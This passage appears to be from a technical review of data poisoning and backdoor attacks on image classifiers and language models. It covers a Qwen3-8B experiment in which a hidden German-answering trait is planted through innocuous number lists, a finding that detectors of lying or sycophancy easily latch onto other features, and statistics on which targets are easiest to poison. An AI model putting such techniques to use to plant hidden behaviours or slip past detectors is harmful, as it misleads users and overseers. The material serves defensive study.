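Two simple rules fit the poisoned data equally well: "a digit from 0 to 4 is a 7" and "a digit with the square is a 7". Without clean digits, the network mostly learned the first rule, which does not apply to an 8. Clean digits contradict the first rule and leave only the second. The second rule doesn't depend on the digit's shape, so it also applies to digits that never appeared with the trigger.

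Clarke and colleagues ruled out the possibility that any additional data would raise the rate. When they added 9,000 more correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead, the rate on these digits fell to 6.2%. Longer training cannot explain the rise either, because every run had 1,500 training steps. With 9,000 clean digits added, the network saw each poisoned digit only about 8 times, instead of about 38.

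Dilution does have a limit. With only 50 poisoned digits, the rate on digit classes that weren't poisoned fell from 13.0% to 9.3% as clean digits increased from 5,000 to 9,000. At 9,000 clean digits, a training batch of 64 contained fewer than 0.5 poisoned digits on average.

The charts show each run as a separate point, but the reported percentages are means, and a mean ASR of 60.5% could come from very different spreads. All twenty networks could be near 60%, or twelve could have an almost perfect backdoor and eight almost none. The difference matters to anyone auditing a single network. Runs can vary much less when the mean ASR is near 100%.

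The effect also occurs in language models. The team instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and collected 5,000 lists of numbers it wrote for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and another copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without that instruction, the new model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. In another experiment, clean examples raised the share of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under a particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%, but the share did not rise comparably under an ordinary instruction.

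Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple regression model. The strength of the hidden trait on prompts with the trigger, as a fraction of its full strength, is

L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) ].

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q the similarity between the clean and the poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Under the model's assumption that a is much smaller than c, training without clean data links the trait to the task.

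With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1) raises L to 0.76, and even unlimited clean data could not raise it above 0.77. These values are close to the measured rates of 0% and 72.0%, but the team chose the constants for illustration, so only the shape of the curve supports the mathematical model. The mathematical model also fails for another language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

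If the same mechanism operates in photographs, it would help explain collateral damage. An ordinary backdoor attack leaves plenty of clean pictures of the source class, here automobiles, in the training set. The network learns from these pictures that the trigger, not the automobile, makes an image a "truck". It can then also label ships with the trigger as trucks, unless the training data includes such ships with the right label.

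### The choice of target class

All these experiments used a fixed target class. Anders and colleagues also varied the class that the trigger accompanied. They made ten versions of MNIST, one for each digit. In each version, they gave 20% of the pictures of one digit a colour and left the rest white, without changing any labels. They trained one network on each version and tested it on validation pictures that all had that colour.

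The colour's effect varied widely across the ten networks. On white digits, all were 98 to 99% accurate. On coloured digits, accuracy fell below 30% in the networks for 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, and most errors were misreadings as the digit that had carried the colour in training. Accuracy in the network for 1 stayed above 50%. The networks for 2 and 4 had learned little or no link between the colour and the digit. Accuracy still fell somewhat in the network for 2, but its errors did not favour 2, so the unfamiliar colour probably just made the digits harder to read.

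The colour was not always easier to detect when it had a stronger effect. The team computed a heatmap for every picture of the affected digit, showing which pixels had contributed to the answer, and checked whether the heatmaps fell into two groups. They separated well for 1, where the colour had changed relatively few answers, but not for 8, even though the network often took coloured digits for 8s.

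These results do not establish that some digits are more susceptible than others, because each digit had its own colour, and a colour close to white changes a picture less than a dark one. Each digit also had only one network, so a second run might have produced a different list. Swapping the colours between digits and training each network several times would have separated these explanations.

The target class should matter least when the attacker changes the labels, because the trigger is then the only useful evidence for the target, whichever class that is. When the labels are true, the trigger competes with the core features of the target class, which may leave more for the network to learn from the trigger in some classes than in others. The resulting differences can still be small. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used reflections like those in a window pane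 as triggers and kept the labels true. Their success rates for five target classes of traffic sign ranged only from about 88% to 92%. Classes can differ more when the network only just learns the trigger, which can then work for one digit and fail for another.

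## When two features both predict the label

A trigger with true labels is one case of two features predicting the same label. To find out why a network relies on one feature more than the other, several groups have built training sets where both features predict the label and test sets that separate them.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues use two properties of a feature to explain how strongly a network relies on it. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. A watermark may be less predictive than an animal's shape but much more available.

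The artificial data have two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two features, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. Each feature equals y·μ, where μ is a constant, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which it has the same sign as y. This share depends only on μ, and is 90% when μ = 1.28 and 85% when μ = 1.04.

The network receives these two features mixed into a list of 100 numbers:

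x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available, because it then changes x more, but leaves its predictivity the same.

Even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut a little. In these data the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.6, and with predictivities of 90% and 85% the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier, with

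reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| ).

The sums run over the grid of n = 900 test inputs, and ŷ is 1 if the network predicts the positive class and 0 otherwise. A network that uses only the shortcut outputs ŷ = 1 on the 450 inputs with a positive z_s. The first sum is 450 and the second is 0, so the network's reliance is +1. A network that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1.

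When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With a large enough difference in availability, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the more available feature, while networks with only linear units had little. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, ResNet-18 likewise relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was less predictive.

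The team also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the units are linear, availability makes no difference. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product α·μ. With the values above, the network would be more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's α exceeded about 1.24 times the core feature's. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

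The results were similar for photographs of birds in which the background also predicted the label. Networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or removing its colour made them rely more on the bird. This is good evidence for availability as a cause, since these edits changed how visible the background was.

### Prediction depth

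With real pictures, nobody can read off α. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measure how easy a feature is by the number of layers a network needs to use it. At each layer k, they find the 29 training pictures whose activations are closest to those of a picture x, and predict its label from theirs. Calling this prediction f_k(x), the prediction depth is the earliest layer after which it stays the same:

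PD(x) = min { k : f_k(x) = f_i(x) for every later layer i }.

The team then joined pairs of pictures, one above the other. Both halves predicted the label perfectly during training. At test time, the top half (the spurious feature) was blank, so high accuracy means that the network had learned to use the bottom half. The table gives means and standard deviations over four runs of ResNet-18, with each dataset's mean depth in brackets. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes.

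| Spurious half | Core half | Core depth minus spurious depth | Accuracy with spurious half blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | −4.6 | 99.5 ± 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | −2.9 | 99.0 ± 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | −1.8 | 98.3 ± 1.1% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 1.1 | 68.8 ± 20.0% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 1.7 | 50.8 ± 3.0% |
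| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 2.8 | 50.5 ± 2.6% |

In five of the six pairs, the networks learned the half with the lower depth in every run. They ignored the spurious half when it was harder and relied on it almost completely when it was easier, so their accuracy fell to chance when it was blank. The exception was the patch paired with MNIST digits, where the half they learned varied with the random seed. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small difference in depth between the two halves.

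That explanation is plausible but rests on a single pair. Results were stable when the difference was 1.7 layers but not when it was 1.1, which is a narrow margin. The pair is also unusual because only one of its two classes had the patch. The network may therefore have treated a blank top half, which also has no patch, as evidence for the other class.

Prediction depth itself varied much less between runs. When the team retrained networks on single datasets, the distributions of depth looked similar across four runs, and the datasets kept the same order by mean depth. This shows that a task is about equally hard in every run. Because each network learned only one dataset, it doesn't show that a network with two easy features will always rely on the same one.

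The measure can still help detect a shortcut. When each of the ten KMNIST classes had a white patch in a different position, mean depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06, and accuracy on characters without the patch was about 8%, no better than guessing. In the team's experiments, such peaks at low depth appeared within two epochs. But how easy a feature is also depends on the network. A patch whose position indicates the label misleads an ordinary network, but not one that processes each part of the picture separately and ignores that part's position.

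### Feature strength

A project at Redwood Research measured ease of learning in text by setting features against each other. In one of its experiments, all the training passages were either Spanish code, with the label X, or English prose, with the label Y. A classifier could tell them apart by language or by the presence of code. The other two combinations show which it had learned:

| | Code | Prose |
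|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, label X | Test: X if it uses language, Y if it uses code |
| English | Test: Y if it uses language, X if it uses code | Training, label Y |

A fine-tuned language model classified the text by its language. The project repeated this with 37 features, including passive voice, lying, capital letters and a planted nonsense word. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 were usable. Each usable pair can also be trained the other way round (in this example, English code against Spanish prose), which makes 1,326 contests. The main experiments used a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and either fine-tuned the whole model or trained a probe, which leaves the model unchanged and fits a simple linear classifier to its internal activations.

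The score of a contest, D(A, B), is the mean log-odds of the label that feature A indicates, taken over the two test combinations. It is positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B. The project found that one number per feature, its strength s, predicts these scores fairly well:

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game.

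In a contest between emotional tone and lying, the emotional training passages contained false claims and the neutral ones were accurate. The classifier then labelled an accurate emotional passage "emotional" with log-odds of 10.4, and a neutral passage full of falsehoods "not emotional" with log-odds of 5.6. If these two passages were typical, D would be 8.0. In a contest between first-person voice and lying, the corresponding figures were 8.8 and 8.0, so D would be 8.4. First-person voice should then beat emotional tone by only 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 60%, whereas the difference of 8.0 between emotional tone and lying corresponds to 99.97%. These are single passages from a test with especially blatant lies, so the figures only illustrate the method.

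To test the formula, the project left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths and predicted the missing score. The fit was 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for probes, where 1 would be perfect. The formula correctly predicted the winning feature in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn an accompanying feature instead.

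For probes, there is a simple reason why the formula works. Suppose that switching feature A on shifts the average activation by a vector u_A, and feature B by u_B. The two training classes then differ by u_A + u_B, and a simple probe measures activations along that direction. A test passage with A but not B lies at (u_A − u_B)/2 from the midpoint, so its score is

(u_A + u_B)·(u_A − u_B)/2 = (|u_A|² − |u_B|²)/2.

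This is a difference between two strengths, and each strength depends only on how far its own feature moves the activations. Training the pair the other way round gives the same result.

Fine-tuning is less predictable, because reversing the correlation between two features can change which one the model learns. When confident, happy passages had one label and hedged, sad passages had the other, the model learned mood. When the labels instead separated confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. Reversing the correlation also changed which feature the model learned in three other pairs: sycophancy and parenthetical asides, sycophancy and hedging, and argumentative structure and a planted string. This mostly happened with features whose activations overlapped, but some overlapping pairs did not change, and the project found no conclusive explanation.

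Fine-tuned models also relied on planted marks far more than one would expect from the marks' effect on average activations. A small change in average activations in response to a trigger is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't rely on the trigger.

Breaking the correlation between the two features in the training data usually makes the classifier rely more on the weaker one. The project added one of the two test combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the other. Reliance shifted towards the weaker feature for nearly every pair, and the classifier got the remaining combination right in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the difference in strength between the features exceeded about 12.7.

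All these figures warrant some caution because AI tools ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the passages, and the researcher checked samples without reviewing the code in detail. The researcher rates the work slightly below an interim update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The researcher's main worry is how the passages were generated.

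### Noise in the data and in training

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, study how randomness shifts the balance between two features. They distinguish data noise, or random variation in the inputs, from optimisation noise, which arises because each weight update uses a small random batch of examples. Their test case is a version of MNIST with digits 0 to 4 in one class, 90% of them red, and digits 5 to 9 in the other, 90% of them green.

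The networks learned the colour quickly and the digits later. Random noise in the pixels made the final networks rely more on colour, while smaller batches made them rely less on it.

Colour predicts the wrong label for 10% of the training pictures, so the network has to fit these by learning the digits or by memorising accidental details of each picture. Intuitively, data noise makes memorising easier because it adds more such details. In the mathematical model, memorising slows the learning of both features, multiplying its speed by e^(−τt), where t is time and τ is the amount of data noise. Added up over all of training, this factor comes to 1/τ, which is 3.3 for τ = 0.3 and 1.25 for τ = 0.8. In simulations that began with colour well ahead, the digits overtook it at τ = 0.3, but at τ = 0.8 learning slowed too soon for them to do so.

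For optimisation noise, Li and colleagues treat training as a game in which every picture is a player. Each picture pushes the weights towards either the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is the drop in its own error. Their formulas give the following payoffs when the shortcut already has a lead (with constants chosen here for illustration):

| | Update trains the core feature | Update trains the shortcut |
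|---|---|---|
| Picture pushes towards the core feature | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Picture pushes towards the shortcut | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Payoffs would be highest if every picture pushed towards the core feature. In an even mixture, however, the average payoff is 0.3 for a picture that pushes towards the core feature (a core picture) and 0.45 for one that pushes towards the shortcut (a shortcut picture). Core pictures have the higher average payoff only when they make up more than 57% of the total. When every update uses the full training set, the mixture is the same for all pictures, and a minority of core pictures shrinks. Small batches vary, and some consist mostly of core pictures by chance. In those batches, a core picture's payoff can reach 1.2, twice the maximum for a shortcut picture. Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, updates on the full set lead every picture to the shortcut and updates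 on small batches lead every picture to the core feature.

The proof needs strong assumptions, including that each feature has its own part of the network and that a picture can push in only two directions. Some of the experimental support is also weak. Test accuracy was 97.10% with the full set and 98.06% with batches of 128, but colour also predicted the label in the test pictures, so the difference is poor evidence about reliance.

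The theory concerns the amount of randomness in training, but a new seed changes only which random choices are made. In the theory's long-run limit, every run of the same procedure ends in the same state. Real training stops much earlier, and Li and colleagues note that a large early lead for the shortcut is hard to reverse. Two runs could therefore end differently if the shortcut happened to gain a larger early lead in one of them, though the theorems do not cover this.

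### Close contests and retraining

These studies suggest that retraining rarely changes which feature a network relies on when one is much easier to learn, but often does when the two are about equally easy. The domino experiments support both parts of this claim, though they include only one closely matched pair. The Redwood Research project adds some evidence from text. Retraining models with new seeds sometimes changed which of two closely matched features they relied on.

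About 40% of those runs failed in another way. The model gave nearly every passage the same label and used neither feature. Such a model has a score D of about zero, because its log-odds count towards feature A in one test combination and equally against it in the other. If the project used D to decide which pairs were close, some pairs may have looked close only because training failed.

An example with invented numbers shows how sharply stability could depend on the difference in strength, D. Suppose D is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 3. If its mean is 12, the weaker feature wins in about one run in 30,000. If its mean is 1, the weaker feature wins in 37% of runs. But even with a mean of 12, D would be below 9 or above 15 in about a third of runs, so the degree of reliance can vary between runs even when the same feature almost always wins.

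The same reasoning may apply to the classes within one network. If a watermark appears in several classes, it competes with core features that are easy to learn in some classes and hard in others. Reliance on the watermark should then vary most between training runs in classes where the watermark and the core features are about equally easy to learn. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared retrained networks class by class. It may also be too simple, because the Redwood Research project found that its ranking did not carry over straightforwardly from two classes to six.

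## Targeted poisons tested on hundreds of retrained classifiers

Four training runs, as in the domino experiments, can show that an outcome depends on the seed, but are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. Studies of targeted poisoning have used far more. In a targeted attack, someone slightly alters some training images, leaving their labels correct, to make the trained network misclassify one particular test image. The attack uses no trigger and leaves the test image unchanged. The alterations are usually hard for a person to notice, but together they steer the weights during training towards values that give the target image the wrong label. Accuracy on other images hardly changes.

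### Six poison sets and 1,800 networks

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, tested how reliably such an attack works on networks trained from random starting weights. The goal was to make the networks label one bird photograph from the CIFAR-10 test set "dog". The team made six poisoned datasets, each time altering the same 500 dog pictures, 1% of the training data, with a different random seed. They then trained 300 new networks on each dataset. For each network they recorded a loss that is negative if the network labels the bird "dog" and positive otherwise.

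The histograms of this loss for the six datasets overlap almost exactly. They are centred on zero, so about half of the networks classified the bird as a dog.

The distribution over runs was therefore reproducible, so anyone who repeated the whole experiment could expect about half the networks to fail on the bird again. But two networks trained separately on the same poisoned pictures would classify the bird differently half the time. With 300 networks, a share near 50% has a sampling error of about 3 points, so small differences between the six datasets could have gone unnoticed.

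In a second experiment on the same bird, Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 72 with 5% poisoned. The loss ended at around 12 without poison, hovered around zero with 0.5%, and settled at about −6 with 5%. All the clean networks labelled the bird correctly, and nearly all of those with 5% poison called it a dog. Validation accuracy levelled off at about 80% in all three groups, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

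The loss on the bird also fluctuated considerably during training because it was measured on a single image. With 0.5% poison, the bird's label may therefore depend on when training stops as well as on the seed. A trigger's attack success rate fluctuates less during training because it is averaged over many images, but it can still differ between seeds, as the next section describes.

### From a margin to an outcome

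The normal distribution used earlier for a contest between two features also explains how the same attack can look random at one strength and dependable at another. Let m be the margin by which the attacker's label leads, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across training runs. The attack succeeds when m is above zero, so the success rate is

P(success) = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table gives some values, along with the chance that two runs have the same outcome and the chance that eight runs in a row succeed.

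| Mean margin | Success rate | Two runs agree | Eight of eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 1σ | 84.1% | 73.3% | 25% |
| 2σ | 97.7% | 95.6% | 83% |
| 3σ | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

The margin varies by the same amount in all four rows. Only the distance between its mean and the threshold changes, which is enough to move the outcome from an even chance to near certainty. As in the contest between two features, runs can differ greatly in reliance even when their outcomes are nearly always the same.

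In the model, raising the mean margin by a quarter of a standard deviation lifts the success rate from 50% to 60% in the first row of the table, but by less than 0.1 percentage points in the last. The six overlapping histograms correspond to the first row, and the networks with 5% poison to somewhere near the bottom.

### Some pictures are easier targets

That bird is one picture, and others of the same class can be much easier or harder to attack. Huang and colleagues used altered frog images to attack the first 20 airplane images in the test set, one at a time, and the success rate varied widely. The paper gives the number of training runs behind each rate as 20 in the text but 12 in the chart's caption. The discrepancy matters little here, because the sampling error near 50% would be 11 points with 20 runs and 14 with 12, too small to account for wide differences.

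They conclude that a poison's success depends more on the particular target picture than on the two classes. They also tested every pair of classes, with five target pictures per class and two networks per picture, using a tenth of the training data. Trucks were the hardest to get misclassified and frogs the easiest. But the same five trucks were the targets each time, so the result may reflect those five pictures more than trucks in general.

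### Why one retraining is not enough

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) designed the tests in *Witches' Brew* to account for variation between training runs as well as between target pictures. They drew ten cases at random, each with its own target picture, pair of classes and altered images, and trained eight new networks on CIFAR-10 for each case. They calculated standard errors from the ten case averages.

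These standard errors make it possible to estimate how much of the variation comes from the case and how much from the training run. If V is the variance of the true success rates between cases, p the overall success rate and SE the standard error, then approximately

10 × SE² = V + [ p(1 − p) − V ] / 8.

The last term is the chance variation that remains after averaging eight networks. In one test, the attack succeeded on 32.5% of the 80 networks, with a standard error of 12.3 points. If all ten cases had been equally easy, the standard error would have been only about 5 points. Solving for V gives 0.14, which is 64% of the total variance p(1 − p) in single outcomes. The training run accounts for the other 36%.

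When Geiping and colleagues ran the MetaPoison attack on the same type of network, a ResNet-18, it succeeded 42.5% of the time, with a standard error of 8.3 percentage points. By the same calculation, differences between cases account for only 18% of the variance and differences between runs for 82%. Ten cases are too few for either estimate to be precise, but the two results suggest that knowing the target picture can help much more in predicting the outcome of one attack than of another.

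An attack with an average success rate close to zero can also work repeatedly on a single picture. A third attack succeeded on 3 of 80 ResNet-18 networks. Its standard error of 3.56 points is possible only if all three successes involved the same picture, so the attack would have worked on three of eight networks for that picture and on none for the other nine.

Training on ImageNet is much slower, so the team trained only one network per case. Their 80% success rate with 0.05% of the data poisoned therefore means the attack worked on eight networks out of ten, and it doesn't show whether those successes came from pictures that were easy to attack or from lucky training runs. They repeated one ImageNet case five times on a commercial Google service that trains classifiers on uploaded data. The attacker's label was among the network's five most likely answers in every run, but it came first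 in only one. An auditor who checked only the final label would have concluded that the poison failed in four of the five runs, even though it had raised the attacker's label in all of them.

### The same attacks under equal conditions

Differences in experimental settings can matter more than differences between seeds. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) first recreated the original tests of four attacks, then ran the attacks under common conditions. Each trial used randomly chosen classes and images. The common conditions included ordinary data augmentation, modern network designs and a limit of 8 out of 255 on changes to any pixel value. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10. The last column averages results over three network designs, with 100 trials each.

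| Attack | Original setting, recreated | Common setting, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (targeted) | 92% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope (targeted) | 88% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor (trigger) | 86% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor (trigger) | 69% | 2.7% |
| Witches' Brew (targeted) | not tested | 26% |

The fall is so steep partly because the two columns involve different tasks. In three of the four original settings, the victim network had already learned from clean pictures, and the attacker only had to influence some further training. Prior training also made a large difference for bullseye polytope, another targeted attack. Under common conditions, it succeeded 85% of the time when the victim retrained only the last layer and the attacker had access to the rest of the network, but 2.3% of the time on networks trained from scratch.

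Changing a single original setting could reduce an attack's success almost as much. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 4% when the victim was a ResNet-18 instead of an older design. It fell to 7% when the team tightened the pixel limit to 8, and also when they mirrored the target picture at test time. The convex polytope attack still succeeded 80% of the time with the tighter pixel limit, but its success rate dropped from 88% to 40% on mirrored pictures. These attacks had evidently taught the network something closely tied to one exact image.

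The evidence on the training algorithm is less clear. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, are much harder to poison than those trained with a variant called Adam. With data augmentation, the convex polytope attack succeeded 37% of the time under Adam and 12% under SGD (the paper's text gives 19% for SGD). But feature collision succeeded 42% of the time under Adam and 51% under SGD, a difference small enough to be chance.

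The benchmark is well suited to comparing attacks but provides little information about retraining. Because every trial has a new target, an average of 26% could mean that Witches' Brew always works on about a quarter of pictures, or that it works on every picture about a quarter of the time. The average also combines success rates of 45% on ResNet-18 (the design the attacker prepared the images for), 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark and obtained 45%, 36% and 8%. With 100 trials, the 11-point difference on MobileNetV2 could be due to chance.

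### Nine hundred attacks on airplanes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured success rates for single targets in much more detail. They used the Witches' Brew method on the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. For each attack, they trained eight networks with different starting weights and 1% of the training data poisoned.

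On average, attacks succeeded in 78.9% of runs, but about 59% of attacks succeeded in all eight runs and about 17% succeeded in three or fewer. If every attack had had the same 78.9% chance in each run, only about 15% would have succeeded in all eight and about 1% in three or fewer. The attacks must therefore have differed a great deal in difficulty.

The remaining 24% of attacks succeeded in four to seven of the eight runs, so their success depended partly on the training run. The same may be true of some attacks in the top group, since an attack that works 92% of the time will succeed in all eight runs about half the time.

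Xu and colleagues argue that averages over random pictures overstate how dangerous the attacks are, and that researchers should report success on the pictures that are hardest to attack. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but the easy pictures are the more pressing problem for a defender, because an attacker who can choose the target can pick an easy one.

### Predicting the difficulty of a target

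To find the hard and easy pictures without running an attack, the team tested several measures that need only clean networks. The first is called ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). It is the share of correct predictions for a picture over many training runs and over every epoch of each run:

EPA(x) = (1 / MN) × Σ [ 1 if run m labels x correctly after epoch n, otherwise 0 ],

where the sum covers M runs of N epochs each. For CIFAR-10, M was 100 and N was 40. A picture that networks classify correctly from early on in every run scores close to 1. The idea is that such a picture is far from the boundaries between classes, so a small amount of poison is unlikely to move it across one. A variant, the dominant prediction score (DPS), replaces the correct label with whichever label the networks gave most often, so it works for unlabelled pictures too.

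Pictures with very high EPA were clearly harder to attack than those with very low EPA. Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, which required 72,000 training runs. Attacks on airplanes succeeded 47% of the time in the high group and 94% in the low group. Attacks on one car with an EPA of 0.9988 succeeded in 16 of 72 runs, while attacks on another with an EPA of 0.0275 succeeded in 71.

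Clean networks nearly always misclassify a car with an EPA of 0.0275, so an attacker gains little by making them misclassify it. This makes part of the contrast less alarming, although the attack still has to produce the specific wrong label that the attacker chose.

EPA is a poor predictor of attack success for typical pictures. On 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success rate of the Witches' Brew method was −0.144, or about 2% of the variance. DPS reached −0.095, which is indistinguishable from zero with 200 pictures. Both measures did better for bullseye polytope, at −0.511 for EPA and −0.390 for DPS. One likely reason for the weak correlations is that most attacks succeed every time, which leaves little variation in success rate for a measure of difficulty to predict.

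Results for dogs support this explanation. With 1% poison, attacks succeeded on 96% of networks for the high-EPA dogs and on 99% for the low-EPA dogs. With 0.1% poison, the success rates were 26% and 66%. The two groups differed little until the attack was weak enough for many runs to fail.

A clean network can be almost certain of a picture's label even when poisoning and retraining would easily change it, so the network's confidence is no substitute for EPA. In one comparison of airplanes, a group with an average confidence of 99.99% in the right label was poisoned successfully 91% of the time. A group with slightly lower confidence, 99.85%, but higher EPA was poisoned successfully 47% of the time. The first group isn't typical, because it was chosen for its combination of high confidence and lower EPA.

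EPA failed to predict attack success on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For one choice of the attacker's label, the Witches' Brew method succeeded 66% of the time on high-EPA pictures, 84% on medium ones and 25% on low ones, although the theory predicts a high success rate for low-EPA pictures. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training pictures per class are too few for predictions to stabilize.

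Two further measures take the attacker's chosen label into account. Poisoning distance is the smallest single step in a clean network's weights that switches its answer to this wrong label, where the step is in the direction that most quickly reduces the error for that label. The other measure estimates a lower limit on the share of training data an attacker would have to poison to reach the altered weights.

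The team compared the easiest and the hardest wrong label for each of the ten true classes. For example, attacks on birds succeeded 84% of the time with the easiest label and 60% with the hardest. Each measure ranked the two labels correctly for eight classes, and both ranked them incorrectly for horses. The differences in the averages were often small compared with the spread between pictures. For airplanes, the mean distance was 0.119 (standard deviation 0.042) for the hardest label and 0.105 (standard deviation 0.030) for the easiest. The measures are therefore more useful for ranking groups of attacks than for deciding whether a particular picture is safe.

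### Groups that are easier to poison

An attacker may also want a classifier to fail on a whole group of inputs. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, studied why this is easier for some groups than for others. They used two-class linear classifiers on artificial points in a plane and on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. They defined the difficulty of an attack as the smallest number of added poisoned examples that makes the classifier misclassify at least half of the group, divided by the number of clean examples. A threshold of half worked better than one of the whole group because a few unusual members often determined how hard it was to change every answer.

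Almost every group was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily. When the classes were well separated, difficulty depended much more on the group, for instance on its position relative to the rest of the data.

The best predictor was a difference in loss. Rose and colleagues compared the clean classifier with an alternative classifier that gets the group wrong but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible:

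loss difference = loss of the alternative on clean data − loss of the clean classifier on clean data.

If the difference is small, the alternative already fits almost as well, and a few poisoned examples can make it fit better. This measure was closely related to difficulty in both the artificial data and the census records. Descriptions that a person would find meaningful were less helpful. Some matched the difficulty of selected groups in the census data but did not generalise well to other groups.

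The difficulty figures are estimates. The true minimum is unknown, so the team used the smallest poisoned set that any of its attacks found. The models are also much simpler than the image classifiers above, but this makes the source of the differences between groups easier to identify. With a penalty on large weights, training this kind of linear classifier has a single best solution, so retraining on the same data gives essentially the same classifier whatever the seed. The differences therefore come from the data rather than from randomness in training.

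## Four backdoor attacks over five seeds and three target classes

Researchers have retrained networks far less often for trigger attacks than for targeted poisons. In their main experiments, Tajalli and colleagues compared ten backdoor attacks, but they made only one network for each of 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, and the target was always the dataset's first class. To find out how much this mattered, they retrained four of the attacks on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and poisoning 5% of the data:

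- BadNets replaces a small patch of the picture with a fixed pattern.
- Blend mixes a second image faintly into the whole picture.
- WaNet bends the whole picture slightly.
- BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels in the picture.

For each attack, the team added four seeds to the original one. They also trained one network with automobile as the target class and one with bird, instead of the original target, airplane. This gave 28 networks in total.

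For BadNets, Blend and BppAttack, ASR and clean accuracy varied by less than 0.5 percentage points over the five seeds. WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and two of its five runs were weaker than the rest. Sampling error is only about half a percentage point on 9,000 test images, so it can't explain this range. The original WaNet run had an ASR of 98.5%, so that run alone didn't reveal the variation.

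Five runs are too few to estimate how often WaNet fails. Two weak runs in five are compatible with a true share of weak runs from about 5% to 85%. Five good runs also don't prove that the other attacks are reliable, because an attack that fails in one run out of ten would still succeed in all five runs 59% of the time.

Changing the target class moved ASR and clean accuracy by less than one point for all four attacks. For WaNet, this is limited evidence that the target doesn't matter, because only one network was trained for each new class. If two in five WaNet runs are weak regardless of target, two new runs will both be strong 36% of the time. For the other three attacks, ASR was close to 100% with every target, which may hide differences in how strongly the networks rely on the trigger.

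### Why WaNet might be harder to learn

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) creates the warp from a 4 by 4 grid of points. It draws a random shift for each point, scales the shifts to a fixed average size, and interpolates smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel. All poisoned pictures get the same warp.

During training, 10% of the pictures get this warp and the target label. Another 20% get the warp with random noise added to it and keep their true label. Without these noisy examples, the networks learned accidental pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself.

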